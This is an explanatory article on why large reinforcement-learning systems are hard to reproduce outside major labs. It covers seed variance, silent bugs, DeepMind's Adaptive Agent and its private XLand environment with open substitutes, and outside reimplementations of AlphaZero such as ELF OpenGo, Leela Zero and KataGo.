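# Why Large Reinforcement-Learning Systems Are Hard to Reproduce Outside Major Industrial Labs

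## What it takes to reproduce a reinforcement-learning system

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer model by letting it act, scoring what it does, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Industrial labs have used it to build programs that play Go and competitive video games, to place components on computer chips, and to train language models that work through mathematics problems and write software. Another team can seldom reproduce a lab's strong RL result from a description of the algorithm alone. The lab's system usually depends on environments, code, trained models and settings from the lab's earlier work (its inherited components), and a paper provides only some of them.

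### The training loop

The model that chooses the actions is the policy. The environment is the simulator, game or task set in which the policy acts, together with the rule that scores it. Training repeats one cycle, often many thousands of times:

1. The policy acts in the environment, for instance by playing a game or answering a question. The record of one attempt is a rollout.
2. The environment gives the rollout a score, the reward.
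3. A program called the learner adjusts the policy's numerical weights so that the actions in high-scoring rollouts become more probable.
4. The adjusted policy goes back into the environment and produces new rollouts.

For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward is often an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the learner compares their rewards, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO also limits how much the probability of any token can usefully change in one update, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

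### The parts of a large system

Large systems run many copies of the environment at once. Programs called actors collect the rollouts while the learner, often on different machines, trains on them. The complete system has at least eight parts.

| Part | What it is | What a paper usually gives |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The simulator, game or task set | A description and some examples, often without the software |
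| Reward | The rule that turns a rollout into a score | The main rule, seldom the treatment of errors and time-outs |
| Algorithm | The rule for updating the policy | Equations or pseudocode, mostly in full |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, network size and the like | Many of the final values, rarely the ones that failed |
| Linking software | The code that carries rollouts to the learner and new weights back to the actors | A diagram or a few paragraphs |
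| Starting checkpoint | The saved copy of a model's weights from which RL begins | A name, and sometimes the weights |
| Compute | The processors and how long they ran | Often nothing, or a partial figure |
| Experience | The engineers' knowledge of what breaks and how to notice it | Very little |

For language models, the starting checkpoint matters a great deal. It comes from pre-training, which is general training on large amounts of text, and often also from fine-tuning, which then adapts the model to a particular kind of task.

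Pan (2026) measured some of these gaps in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, comparing 31 papers from 2025 whose RL methods had made it into popular open-source training software with 150 whose methods had not. In each group, 44 percent of the papers linked their training code, but only 19 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second gave compute figures. Pan also checked the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) for 13 widely adopted RL methods. Only six reports state that the training used any of these methods, though two of the other reports predate most of them. Seven of the 13 models were trained on in-house software.

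The pattern is older than language models. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of the prominent systems that spread RL over many machines, including DeepMind's IMPALA and R2D2, were not fully open source.

Two teams that follow the same paper but use different training libraries could unknowingly train on different rewards, because the libraries can differ in details that nobody thinks to describe. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) found that when the scoring program crashes on an answer, the library Verifiers records a reward of zero, while Hugging Face's TRL records a missing value. A zero can make the model less likely to give that answer again, even if it was correct.

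### Rerun, reimplementation and capability match

People use "reproduce" to mean several different things. A rerun uses the original team's code, data and environment. A reimplementation rebuilds the system from its published description. A capability match reaches the same performance by any method.

OpenAI's 2019 work on training language models from human preferences shows how a system can pass one of these tests and fail another. OpenAI had released the code, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a team's attempt to run it four years later. Part of the original data was corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar data. The code depended on outdated software and worked only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 processors, which a single cloud provider offered. The team could not repeat the original run exactly, but its reimplementation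 produced learning curves nearly identical to those of the old code on two tasks, writing in a positive tone and writing descriptively. On summarisation, however, training was brittle, and the team had trouble reproducing the behaviour that OpenAI had reported.

A year later, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) matched the capability of a related system. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work from scratch and documented more than 20 implementation details. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They also reproduced the original pattern of larger models doing better. But because their models were bigger than the OpenAI model they beat, that comparison cannot by itself confirm that the original recipe does what OpenAI reported. This limitation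 matters a lot for checking a scientific claim, though hardly at all for building a good summariser.

### Why RL is harder to repeat than training on a fixed dataset

In ordinary supervised training, the dataset exists before training starts, so two teams with the same data train on the same examples whatever their models do. In RL, the policy generates its own data. If one team's policy is slightly worse in the first hour, it collects slightly different rollouts, the learner trains on those, and each new policy can drift further from the original.

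Some of these differences are pure chance. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's initial weights. Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested the seed's effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), when RL mostly meant small networks controlling simulated robots. They trained TRPO, then a standard algorithm, on a running figure called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two resulting curves differed by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.0016), and a reader shown only those curves would have taken them for two different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

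Code mattered at least as much. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average scores of about 1,939, 834 and 205. PPO, another standard algorithm, scored 2,790 on a hopping task when its policy network had two 64-unit layers, but 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. These are toy problems, so the figures should not be applied to large systems.

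Timing becomes another source of variation when the work is spread over many machines. The learner may send out new weights while an actor is halfway through a rollout, so that several versions of the policy contribute to one record. In the Cleanba work, Huang and colleagues ran an IMPALA system with and without a one-second pause after each learner update, keeping all other settings the same. The acting policy changed about once during a 240-step rollout with the pause and 12 or 13 times without it. The learning curves, over ten seeds, were visibly different. The team designed the test to magnify the effect and showed it in only one game, but the result means that slower hardware can alter what a policy learns as well as how long the learning takes.

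Bugs also make reproduction difficult, because a broken RL program often runs to the end without an error but learns less, which looks much like bad luck or a poor setting. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes in detail Matthew Rahtz's reimplementation of a 2017 method by OpenAI and DeepMind for training an agent from human feedback. Training failed for a couple of months because the code scaled rewards and image data wrongly at one stage. The obvious measure to check, the accuracy of the network that predicted rewards, looked fine throughout. Rahtz later corrected a mistake elsewhere in that network, and the correction broke training completely.

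Rahtz planned to spend three months of spare time on the project, but it took about eight. Getting the program to work on even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. The project used 442 hours of GPU time and 7,700 core-hours of CPU time on rented machines, plus 1,500 hours on a university cluster, and the cloud bill was about $850. Near the end, Rahtz restarted three copies of a job that had worked before, and only one succeeded. This is one person's experience, and a more experienced engineer would have been quicker, but money was plainly a smaller obstacle for Rahtz than not knowing where to look for problems.

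### Does the problem persist in language-model RL?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find many of the same reproducibility problems in language models, though random seeds seem to matter less in some of the newer systems.

Silent errors still occur in reinforcement learning for language models. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in TRL's version of GRPO. Under one option, the code used an average over a whole answer where it needed a separate value for each token. Affected runs trained on wrong updates without crashing, and the bug remained until a contributor spotted it in the code. Differences between software packages can do similar damage even when neither has a bug. Hugging Face found that Adam, the routine that applies the updates, treats one setting differently in PyTorch and TensorFlow. With the same value in both, the PyTorch policy moved about six times as far as the TensorFlow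 policy early in training, by a standard measure of distance between policies.

On seeds the evidence conflicts. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about RL on one or a few GPUs, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs that differ only in seed. The usual formula for the number of runs needed per method is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / Δ²

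where σ is that standard deviation and Δ is the improvement to detect, with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For a 5-point gain, n is 16. For a 2-point gain it is about a hundred, far more than anyone runs.

Other teams saw much steadier training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its runs on programming problems with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and roughly 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a small model to find items on a computer screen, and three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint ended within a point of each other on every test. Three seeds are few, but a 5-point standard deviation would rarely produce results that close.

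Part of the disagreement may come from the tests rather than the training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the evaluation seed on finished models produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer adds more than 3 points. When the paper re-evaluated a group of small RL-trained models under uniform conditions, many of the published gains fell within this noise, so an outsider could fail to reproduce such a gain without having made a mistake.

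Results can also vary between runs when the dataset is fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with different seeds, and the variation between runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. RL differs in degree. RL for simulated control tasks is still as erratic as it was in 2017, judging by *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), where pairs of repeated runs differed by up to 47 percent in total reward.

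In language-model RL, the settings and the starting model seem to determine the outcome more than the seed does. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studied collapse, in which the reward suddenly drops and training breaks down. At each learning rate that led to collapse, all three seeds collapsed at the same point, while at lower rates all three stayed stable for the 500 steps of the test. When the WinDOM team tried GRPO directly on the base model, without the preparatory fine-tuning, accuracy never rose above 30 percent. The starting model matters so much because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. If the policy fails every time, the rewards are all equal and GRPO has no signal to learn from.

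Outsiders can easily miss both conditions, even though the original lab can meet them without difficulty. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) used released code and data to try to reproduce five published methods for making language models state fewer falsehoods. With one of them, KnowRL, the model ended up refusing to answer questions in every run that used the released learning rate or skipped the preparatory stage. The researchers wrote to all five original teams about mismatches between the papers and the released files, and one team had replied by the time they published.

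## The Adaptive Agent and the private XLand environment

Researchers had code and data to re-test those five factuality methods, but outsiders have no such starting point for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), because DeepMind trained it in XLand, a simulated 3D world that the company has kept private. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent in detail and reports how its performance scales with the size of its model, the length of its memory and the variety of its training tasks. Only people with access to XLand can rerun these experiments.

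### What the agent does

An XLand task puts a player in a small landscape of platforms and ramps that contains cubes, spheres and pyramids. The player receives a first-person camera image and a goal, such as holding a black cube, and earns reward on every step at which the goal is met. Some tasks include a second player.

XLand 2.0, which DeepMind made for AdA, adds production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects that appear when the condition is met. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. A task can hide some or all of its rules from the player, and many tasks contain dead-end rules that use up objects the player needs. Goals, objects and rules combine into at least 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks.

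The player gets several attempts, or trials, at the same task:

1. A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, which gives the agent 75 to 300 steps.
2. The world then returns to its starting state, but the agent's memory carries on into the next trial.
3. After the last trial the memory resets as well, and a new task begins.

The agent's weights stay fixed throughout a test. It keeps what it learns about the task in its memory, a Transformer network that can draw on about 1,800 earlier steps. The agent develops this ability because training uses the rewards from all the trials of a task, up to six. A policy that uses the early trials to find out the hidden rules, and remembers them, collects more reward later, so training favours it. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

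In one test task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule creates the cube from two other objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With only one or two trials, AdA tries out combinations and sometimes destroys the objects it needs. With more trials, it goes to the right objects more directly, and by the eighth its score is close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

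Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80 percent of 1,000 procedurally generated tasks that it had not seen in training. Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-designed tasks to 100 people. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both people and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. The people reported lag while playing, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.

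### How performance scaled

The scaling experiments varied one thing at a time.

| What varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | Seven models from 6 million to 265 million parameters, with 75 billion training steps each | Scores rose with size, and rose fastest when the agent had many trials |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps, with a 23-million-parameter model | Scores rose with length, even when all the trials already fitted into a shorter memory |
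| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion, with 23 and 75 million parameters | The larger pool gave higher scores, and the larger model gained more from it |
| Variety of landscapes | One empty room or 4,000 landscapes | In the empty room, scores fell beyond 42 million parameters. With varied landscapes they rose up to at least 75 million |

For model size, the points lie roughly on a straight line when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the parameter count N and the vertical axis shows −log(1 − s), where s is the score. A straight line on these axes means

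1 − s ≈ c · N^(−b)

with constants b and c, so the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score shrinks as a power of the model's size. This resembles the scaling laws that researchers had found for language models, but the evidence is thinner. The paper describes the range as two to three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 6 million to 265 million is a factor of 44, or about 1.6 orders.

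The result also changes if the models get equal computation instead of equal training steps. With 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the smallest model could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a mid-sized model with 57 million Transformer parameters scored best. Most of the large model's computation went to acting in the environment. Choosing one action took about 27 billion operations, compared with 4 billion for one step of learning. Bauer and colleagues suspected that their software handled these single-action requests inefficiently, and when they counted only the learner's computation, larger models again scored better. The best model size for a fixed amount of computation therefore depends partly on how well a team has engineered the link between policy and environment, which an outsider would have to rebuild.

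Large models also needed distillation. For the first 4 billion steps of training, AdA learned partly by imitating a smaller agent that DeepMind had already trained. A model with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million without this stage, but clearly better with it. An outside team that skipped distillation could therefore find that larger models perform worse and wrongly conclude that the original result was false.

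The empty-room result is the weakest of the four. Only one model in that series had more than 42 million parameters. The two series also used different teachers, so the paper's results cannot separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the landscape.

The scoring also depends on the project's own agent. Each score is the agent's reward divided by the reward that a fine-tuned copy of AdA earned on the same task. A team that rebuilt XLand perfectly could fine-tune its own agent as a reference, but its scores would not be on quite the same scale.

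### What AdA inherited

The largest inherited component was the environment. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) introduced the first XLand, which runs on the commercial game engine Unity, and a formal language for goals. The language's basic statements describe physical relations, such as an opponent being near a purple sphere. Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" produces goals as different as finding an object and playing hide and seek. A program can check every such statement, so it can generate and score new games without human help. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the project's last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes over the course of 200 billion steps.

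XLand 2.0 kept the fundamentals of the game, landscape and co-player systems. The AdA paper refers readers to the 2021 paper for the method of generating landscapes. Both papers explain the design at length, but the software is not public.

The learning algorithm, Muesli, came from a 2021 conference paper. Besides choosing actions, a Muesli agent learns to predict rewards and its own future choices a few steps ahead (four, in AdA's case). The AdA team used Muesli in place of V-MPO, the algorithm Stooke and colleagues had used, and kept the environment. Outsiders can work from the published description of Muesli and from AdA's settings.

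Task selection mattered because most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. The AdA team adapted two existing methods:

- No-op filtering extends a technique from the 2021 XLand project. The agent plays a candidate task ten times, and so does a policy that does nothing. The task enters training only if the agent's results differ enough from doing nothing, vary between attempts, and leave room for improvement.
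- Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent's predictions of reward are still poor, and returns to them repeatedly. Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel, who both contributed to AdA, had co-written the published version that the team adapted.

Both methods beat random sampling by a wide margin. The paper gives the thresholds and archive sizes. It also describes a change that an outsider could easily have missed. The archive uses prediction errors from the last trial only, since errors in the first trials may just reflect the agent's exploration. These methods are among the most portable parts of AdA, though the thresholds suit XLand's rewards and might need new values elsewhere.

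Training from a teacher also continued earlier practice. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. Past winners also joined the pool of opponents, similar to DeepMind's earlier approach with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system. The single-player AdA did not need any of those old agents, because its teacher had trained from scratch for 25 billion steps. But the teacher in the empty-room experiment was the last of more than six generations that began in XLand 1.0, and a published description of the method is a poor substitute for those trained models.

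The software for building and training the network was the most open part. AdA used JAX, a public library for fast numerical computing, and DeepMind's tools for it. One of these tools, the neural-network library Haiku, is available from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. These libraries save an outsider a good deal of work, but they contain no XLand tasks.

Some of AdA's inputs appear to be left over from XLand 1.0. In that version a goal could combine several conditions, up to six in the evaluation games, while a goal in XLand 2.0 has only one. AdA still received its goal as a grid of six rows and six columns, in which every row after the first was always zero. A second grid of the same size never changed. Two lists of six numbers each contained the previous reward and five zeros. Bauer and colleagues explain all four inputs with the phrase "legacy reasons". Together the inputs contained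 84 numbers, of which 77 were constant or copies of another number in the set.

These leftovers probably did the agent no harm. They suggest that DeepMind's team began with a working observation format and found it easier to keep the unused slots than to redesign it. A team starting from the papers would have a cleaner format, but it would first have to write and debug everything that DeepMind's format already worked with.

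Experience also carried over. Three of the 2021 paper's authors contributed to AdA, and the AdA paper thanks five others for help that included early guidance, an early version of the production rules and a prototype of them.

### What the training cost

The single-player AdA had 353 million parameters in all, 169 million of them in the Transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps. It ran on 64 TPUv3 devices, Google's processors for machine learning, for about five weeks: one for the teacher and four for AdA itself. The agent was still improving when training stopped. In device-years, the cost was

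64 devices × 5 weeks ÷ 52 weeks per year ≈ 6 device-years.

This figure covers one successful run by a team that already knew what to do. It excludes the separate two-player agent, failed runs, and the search for good settings, which covered a grid of 18 combinations for prioritised level replay alone. It also excludes the machines that simulated XLand, the whole 2021 project, and the time of the paper's 25 credited contributors, some of whom worked on developing and testing XLand.

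Training all seven models behind the scaling results for 75 billion steps takes about three times the computation of AdA's own four-week run, based on the paper's estimates of operations per step and assuming each step of learning needs one step of acting. At the same hardware efficiency, that would be around 15 device-years for one row of the table above.

Six device-years of compute is a lot for a university group, but some outside teams could have managed it. Some teams that rebuilt DeepMind's Go programs used several times as much. A team that could pay for the processors to reproduce AdA would still have lacked the private XLand environment.

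### A fast grid world as a substitute

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, gave two reasons for building a substitute for XLand. They wrote that five weeks of training was out of reach for most academic labs, and that even labs with the resources could not use XLand because it was not publicly available. They argued that such demands had pushed most research on adaptive agents towards very simple test problems, such as basic navigation, which cannot show where a method stops scaling.

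Their environment keeps XLand's system of goals and production rules but replaces the 3D world with a board of square tiles. The agent can move forward, turn, pick up an object, put it down, or operate things such as doors. It has to work out which objects combine to make others, often through a chain of rules, while avoiding dead ends. The library comes with up to three million ready-made rule sets, some with as many as 18 rules.

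The speed comes largely from running the simulation on the GPU. Many RL systems run the environment on CPUs and the policy on a GPU, so data must travel between them at every step. Nikulin and colleagues wrote their environment in JAX, which lets the game and the training loop run together on the GPU. Training on small boards reached nearly a million steps per second on one Nvidia A100 GPU. AdA's training took four weeks for 100 billion steps, or about 41,000 steps per second on 64 devices combined.

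The library includes a simple adaptive agent as a starting point for others. The agent uses a recurrent network, an older kind of memory than the Transformer, and is trained with PPO. After ten billion steps, which took three to five hours on one GPU, it was still far from solving the harder sets of tasks. The team then trained it for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA, which took three days on eight GPUs, but it still performed well below the optimum. In another experiment, the agent trained on three types of goal, and its scores dropped sharply on new types, even with the easiest set of rules.

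The trillion-step run used 24 device-days, around one ninetieth of AdA's device time, though the two kinds of processor are not equivalent. More importantly, each step in the grid world requires far less computation, because there is no physics to simulate and the agent normally receives a small table of codes for nearby tiles and colours instead of a camera image. XLand-MiniGrid also lacks other players, procedurally generated landscapes and the 30 hand-designed test tasks.

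An optional setting turns the codes into pictures, which gives a rough idea of how much the simplification speeds up training. With pictures as input, training on one GPU fell to about 20,000 steps per second. The environment itself could still run at millions of steps per second, but the larger images and network left room for far fewer parallel games. Much of the substitute's training speed therefore comes from sparing the agent the work of interpreting images, which AdA had to learn as well as how to adapt.

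### Can the substitute test the original claim?

Researchers had considered this question before XLand-MiniGrid existed. Soon after the 2021 XLand paper, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner published *Proposal*, a blog post on scaling laws for RL. They suggested measuring how the computation needed for good performance grows with task complexity. They noted that DeepMind had not released XLand, and outlined a cheaper version of the experiment in a flat world with simple moving points. They thought it could show whether such laws exist, but were unsure how far the results would apply to larger environments.

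If an outside team trained larger and larger Transformers in the grid world XLand-MiniGrid and scores rose along a curve similar to DeepMind's, that would be useful evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to XLand. It would not show whether DeepMind's measurements were right, because the slope of the curve and the best model size could both differ in a world with images and physics.

A failure would be even harder to interpret. The AdA paper reports that larger models stopped helping when the agent trained in a single empty room, so finding no benefit from larger models in a simple grid world would be consistent with the original claim. A missing teacher or a different learning algorithm could also produce that result. A negative result in the substitute could therefore hardly count against AdA.

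The trillion-step experiment has the same weakness, because it did not include the design that Bauer and colleagues said would work. They had already found that a recurrent network without an attention mechanism (which lets a network look back at stored memories) could not adapt in XLand. The grid-world agent was such a network, so its poor results fit their finding.

XLand-MiniGrid is a much better substitute for testing the paper's claims about methods. An outside team can check whether attention beats plain recurrent memory, whether choosing tasks by difficulty beats choosing them at random, and whether a small teacher helps a large student. DeepMind presented these as general lessons, so they ought to hold in other environments with hidden rules. XLand-MiniGrid also takes little enough compute to run several seeds per experiment, whereas Bauer and colleagues used one seed when comparing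 components, saying that results varied little between seeds.

### Rebuilding XLand in three dimensions

A closer copy of XLand would make a stronger test. DeepMind has released other environments, including the two-dimensional Lab2D, but its 2021 announcement of XLand did not mention releasing the software. *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Brennan, Williams and colleagues, reported that neither version of XLand was open source, so other researchers could not build on the work or validate its results. No public release has come to light since.

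Brennan and colleagues responded by building OpenXLand, a public 3D environment in Unity with camera images, ramps and production rules. It offers six million landscapes and six million sets of rules, for 36 trillion combinations. The team had to assume some details. For example, it assumed that DeepMind's players sense and act in XLand much as an earlier DeepMind paper on Unity environments had described. It also added features that XLand 2.0 does not have, such as rules with several conditions at once, so OpenXLand resembles the original but is not an exact copy. Another project, ICLand, is rebuilding XLand in JAX, but PyPI's *ICLand* page gives no training results.

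OpenXLand restores most of what the grid world left out, but it runs much more slowly. In the team's tests, it ran at no more than 500 steps per second, even with up to 64 copies of the environment in parallel. At that rate, AdA's 100 billion steps would take more than six years. To match the pace of DeepMind's four-week run, an outside team would need more than 80 such set-ups running at once, in addition to the processors for training the agent.

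## AlphaZero's reimplementation by companies and volunteers

AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for learning Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The rules of all three games are public, and a competent programmer can write an exact simulator from them, so outsiders who wanted to rebuild AlphaZero didn't need access to a private environment, as they did with XLand. By the middle of 2019, Facebook, two volunteer projects and a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street had built superhuman programs with AlphaZero's method. The Jane Street program, KataGo, needed about a fiftieth of the computation that Facebook used.

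### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. Both begin with random moves and learn entirely from self-play. At the core is a neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives every move a probability and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training, as described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, repeats four steps:

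1. Before every move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. Go papers often call these simulations rollouts or playouts.
2. The program picks a move at random, with each move's chance in proportion to the number of simulations that tried it.
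3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. The learner adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's preferences and its estimates closer to the actual results.

Within a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

V + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average of the network's estimates after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from the same position. The second term shrinks as a move collects visits, which sends later simulations to other plausible moves. The search constant c sets how strong this effect is.

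The learner then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate. As the network improves, so does the next search.

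### What DeepMind published and withheld

The 2017 preprint gave the formulas, the network's inputs, the learning rates and the hardware. DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 of Google's TPUs, and the chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which added pseudocode for the whole algorithm. It also reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. DeepMind did not release the source code or the trained weights, and it filed three patent applications.

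Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) argue in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that releasing AlphaZero's code and weights would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. This is true for checking how well AlphaZero plays, since anyone with the weights could have tested it, but training a new network would still have cost about as much.

Tanksley and Wunsch also suggest why outside attempts to copy the first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, failed. It learned from hundreds of thousands of games by strong human players before it started self-play, and outsiders had trouble obtaining that many game records. AlphaGo Zero needed none, so anyone with enough computers could generate the same kind of training data as DeepMind.

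Missing data was probably only part of the problem, because several groups, including one at Facebook, had trained Go networks on human games by 2015. AlphaGo Zero was also simpler to build. The first AlphaGo used separate networks, trained in different ways, to choose moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero combined them into one network with one training loop. It used a new network to generate games only if that network won at least 55 percent of its test games against the current one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

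### Facebook's ELF OpenGo

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) documents Facebook's reimplementation in unusual detail. The team generated self-play games on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs and trained the network on eight more. The run took about 16 days, and the program reached superhuman strength after nine. The researchers followed AlphaZero's published settings where they could, but DeepMind's papers left several settings unspecified or ambiguous.

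| Setting | What it does | What was missing | Facebook's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search constant | Balances promising moves against little-explored ones | The value | 1.5, which clearly beat 0.5 and 5 in shortened training runs |
| Virtual loss | Temporarily marks down a line of play so that parallel searches do not all examine it | The value | 1, which has a natural interpretation as a temporary lost game. Six other values won between 22 and 49 percent of games against it |
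| Replay-buffer size | Sets how many recent games the learner draws on | AlphaZero's value | 500,000 games, as in AlphaGo Zero |
| Move temperature | Sets how far the most-visited move dominates the others | Whether the drop to zero after 30 moves of self-play also applied to the training targets | 1 for every move in the training targets |

Some of these settings did not have to be exact. A virtual loss of 0.5 did about as well as 1, and KataGo, with a search constant of 1.1, later learned much faster than ELF OpenGo. A poor guess could still hurt performance, as the results for a search constant of 5 show, and checking each guess about training required a new training run.

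The team also ran into problems that a fuller description of AlphaZero might not have prevented. At one stage it accidentally gave the move probabilities 1/362 of their proper weight in training. The program still reached a respectable amateur level but then barely improved. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, caused another problem. Common implementations kept outdated averages, which weakened the program until the team began recalculating them after every 1,000 training steps.

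The best-known result of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, came from an earlier prototype. In 2018 the prototype played 20 games against four professionals ranked among the world's top 30 and won all of them. It ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds per move, while the humans had unlimited time and a financial incentive to win. Facebook itself could not reproduce the prototype because the team had changed the code during training. Tian and colleagues released the prototype's weights but declined to describe its training in detail.

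The documented 16-day run trained a new network from scratch with a fixed procedure. This network never played the professionals, but by the end of training it won 60 percent of its games against the prototype, which had beaten them decisively. Tian and colleagues inferred that the new network was superhuman too, which is a safe inference. They were less certain that the network equalled AlphaZero, calling the two "arguably comparable" in strength, because AlphaZero's weights were private and the two could not play each other.

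ELF OpenGo also reproduced one of AlphaGo Zero's weaknesses, its difficulty with ladders. A ladder is a long, predictable chase across the board that human beginners learn to read after a few examples. DeepMind found that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders very late. Facebook's team tested its networks on 100 ladder positions throughout training and saw them improve, get worse and improve again without ever fully mastering ladders. This shared flaw is specific enough to be good evidence that the reimplementation learned in much the same way as the original.

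### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

Volunteers began reimplementing DeepMind's work before Facebook did. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, within days of DeepMind's paper. According to Leela Zero's project page, the program would be about as strong as the original if it had DeepMind's weights, but recomputing those weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware.

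The project therefore asked the public for computing time. Volunteers installed a small program that connected to a central server, played games in the background and uploaded each game as it finished. The project began with small networks, which are quick to run, and moved to larger ones as play improved.

Volunteers trained Leela Zero for well over a year. In the spring of 2018, it was the strongest open-source Go program, but Facebook's prototype beat it by 980 games to 18. Leela Zero's later networks became stronger than Facebook's final one when both ran the same number of simulations per move, though they were twice as deep and so took longer to run. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), Leela Zero trained partly on games generated with Facebook's networks, which probably sped up its learning, while bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 percent of the run.

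Leela Chess Zero, led by Stockfish developer Gary Linscott, began applying the same approach to chess in January 2018. Volunteers' computers generated the training games. After every few tens of thousands of games, the project trained a new network and distributed it to the volunteers if it beat the old one. In April 2018 the program entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for chess programs. Its only win in 28 games came when its opponent crashed. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the championship's final. The volunteers needed about 16 months to win the title, whereas AlphaZero had trained on chess for nine hours.

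DeepMind's journal paper appeared in the middle of this period, and the volunteers could then check their guesses against the pseudocode. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists differences that the team found. One was that AlphaZero, in training games, chose its moves partly at random only for each side's first 15 moves. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) names temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, as the main cause of Leela's weak endgames. Another difference was that AlphaZero's search treated untried moves as losing, whereas Leela had estimated their value from the preceding position. After experiments in December 2018, the team concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good".

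These corrections helped, but a copy could play well without matching the original exactly. KataGo kept Leela's way of estimating untried moves and still learned far more efficiently than earlier programs.

### KataGo and the fall in cost

When the journal paper came out, Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American that the method worked, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs". Two months later, Facebook AI (2019) released the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks from its documented run, partly because it expected that most researchers could not afford to repeat the training even with the code.

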